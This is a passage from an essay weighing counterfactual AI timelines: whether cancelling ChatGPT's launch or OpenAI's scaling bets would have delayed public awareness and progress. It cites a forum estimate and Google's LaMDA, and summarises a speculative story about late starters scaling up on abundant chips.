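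The essay's account of a slower build-out is plausible, but it gives little reason to think that cancelling one launch would have kept AI out of public view for so long. GPT-4, Claude and Bing's chatbot were all close to release, and any of them could have excited the public, as could later models that were able to reason or write whole programs. If four launches each had an even chance of becoming a sensation, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that all four would fail would be about 6%. The true chance could be higher, because a public bored by one chatbot may ignore the next. Still, most versions of this scenario include a sensation in 2023 or 2024, and a 16-month lag is near the pessimistic end.

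### If OpenAI had never bet on large models

The estimate of three to seven years is for how long the world would have waited for a model like ChatGPT's if OpenAI had neither scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 nor invested in human-feedback training. That is a different question from what would have happened without ChatGPT's launch. The estimate comes from a reply to Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), an essay that defended OpenAI against some of its critics. The commenter thought that few organisations could have made those bets and fewer would have wanted to.

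The commenter considered two deliberately simple accounts of progress. If progress depends only on the price of computing, OpenAI could not have changed when AGI arrives, though it could have produced the models along the way sooner. If progress depends on a series of discoveries, making one of them early brings forward everything after it. The commenter thought reality was closer to the second account but admitted that the estimate of three to seven years was a rough guess.

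Even for this question, seven years looks too long. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, and many of Google's staff could see what it could do. GPT-3's success may have encouraged Google to train larger models, so LaMDA isn't fully independent evidence. But Google had invented the transformer, which both companies used, and it had plenty of chips. In the same discussion, another participant guessed that Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own chatbots when ChatGPT came out. That guess is compatible with the longer one because it assumes OpenAI still did everything it had done before November 2022.

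A piece of speculative fiction goes much further and removes DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the early worry about AI's dangers that helped create them. In this story, cloud companies sell language models as dull business software, most people first hear of them in 2025, and nobody announces a race. But by early 2027, companies are spending billions of dollars on training, using much better chips than labs had in 2024. They quickly catch up with real-world AI progress, but have done far less work on safety.

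As the story illustrates, a late starter can scale up much faster than a pioneer could if chips keep improving while nobody trains large models. But chips are plentiful in the story partly because the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic. Without a change like that, weaker demand for AI would also have led to fewer AI chip factories, and late starters would have had to wait for more to be built.
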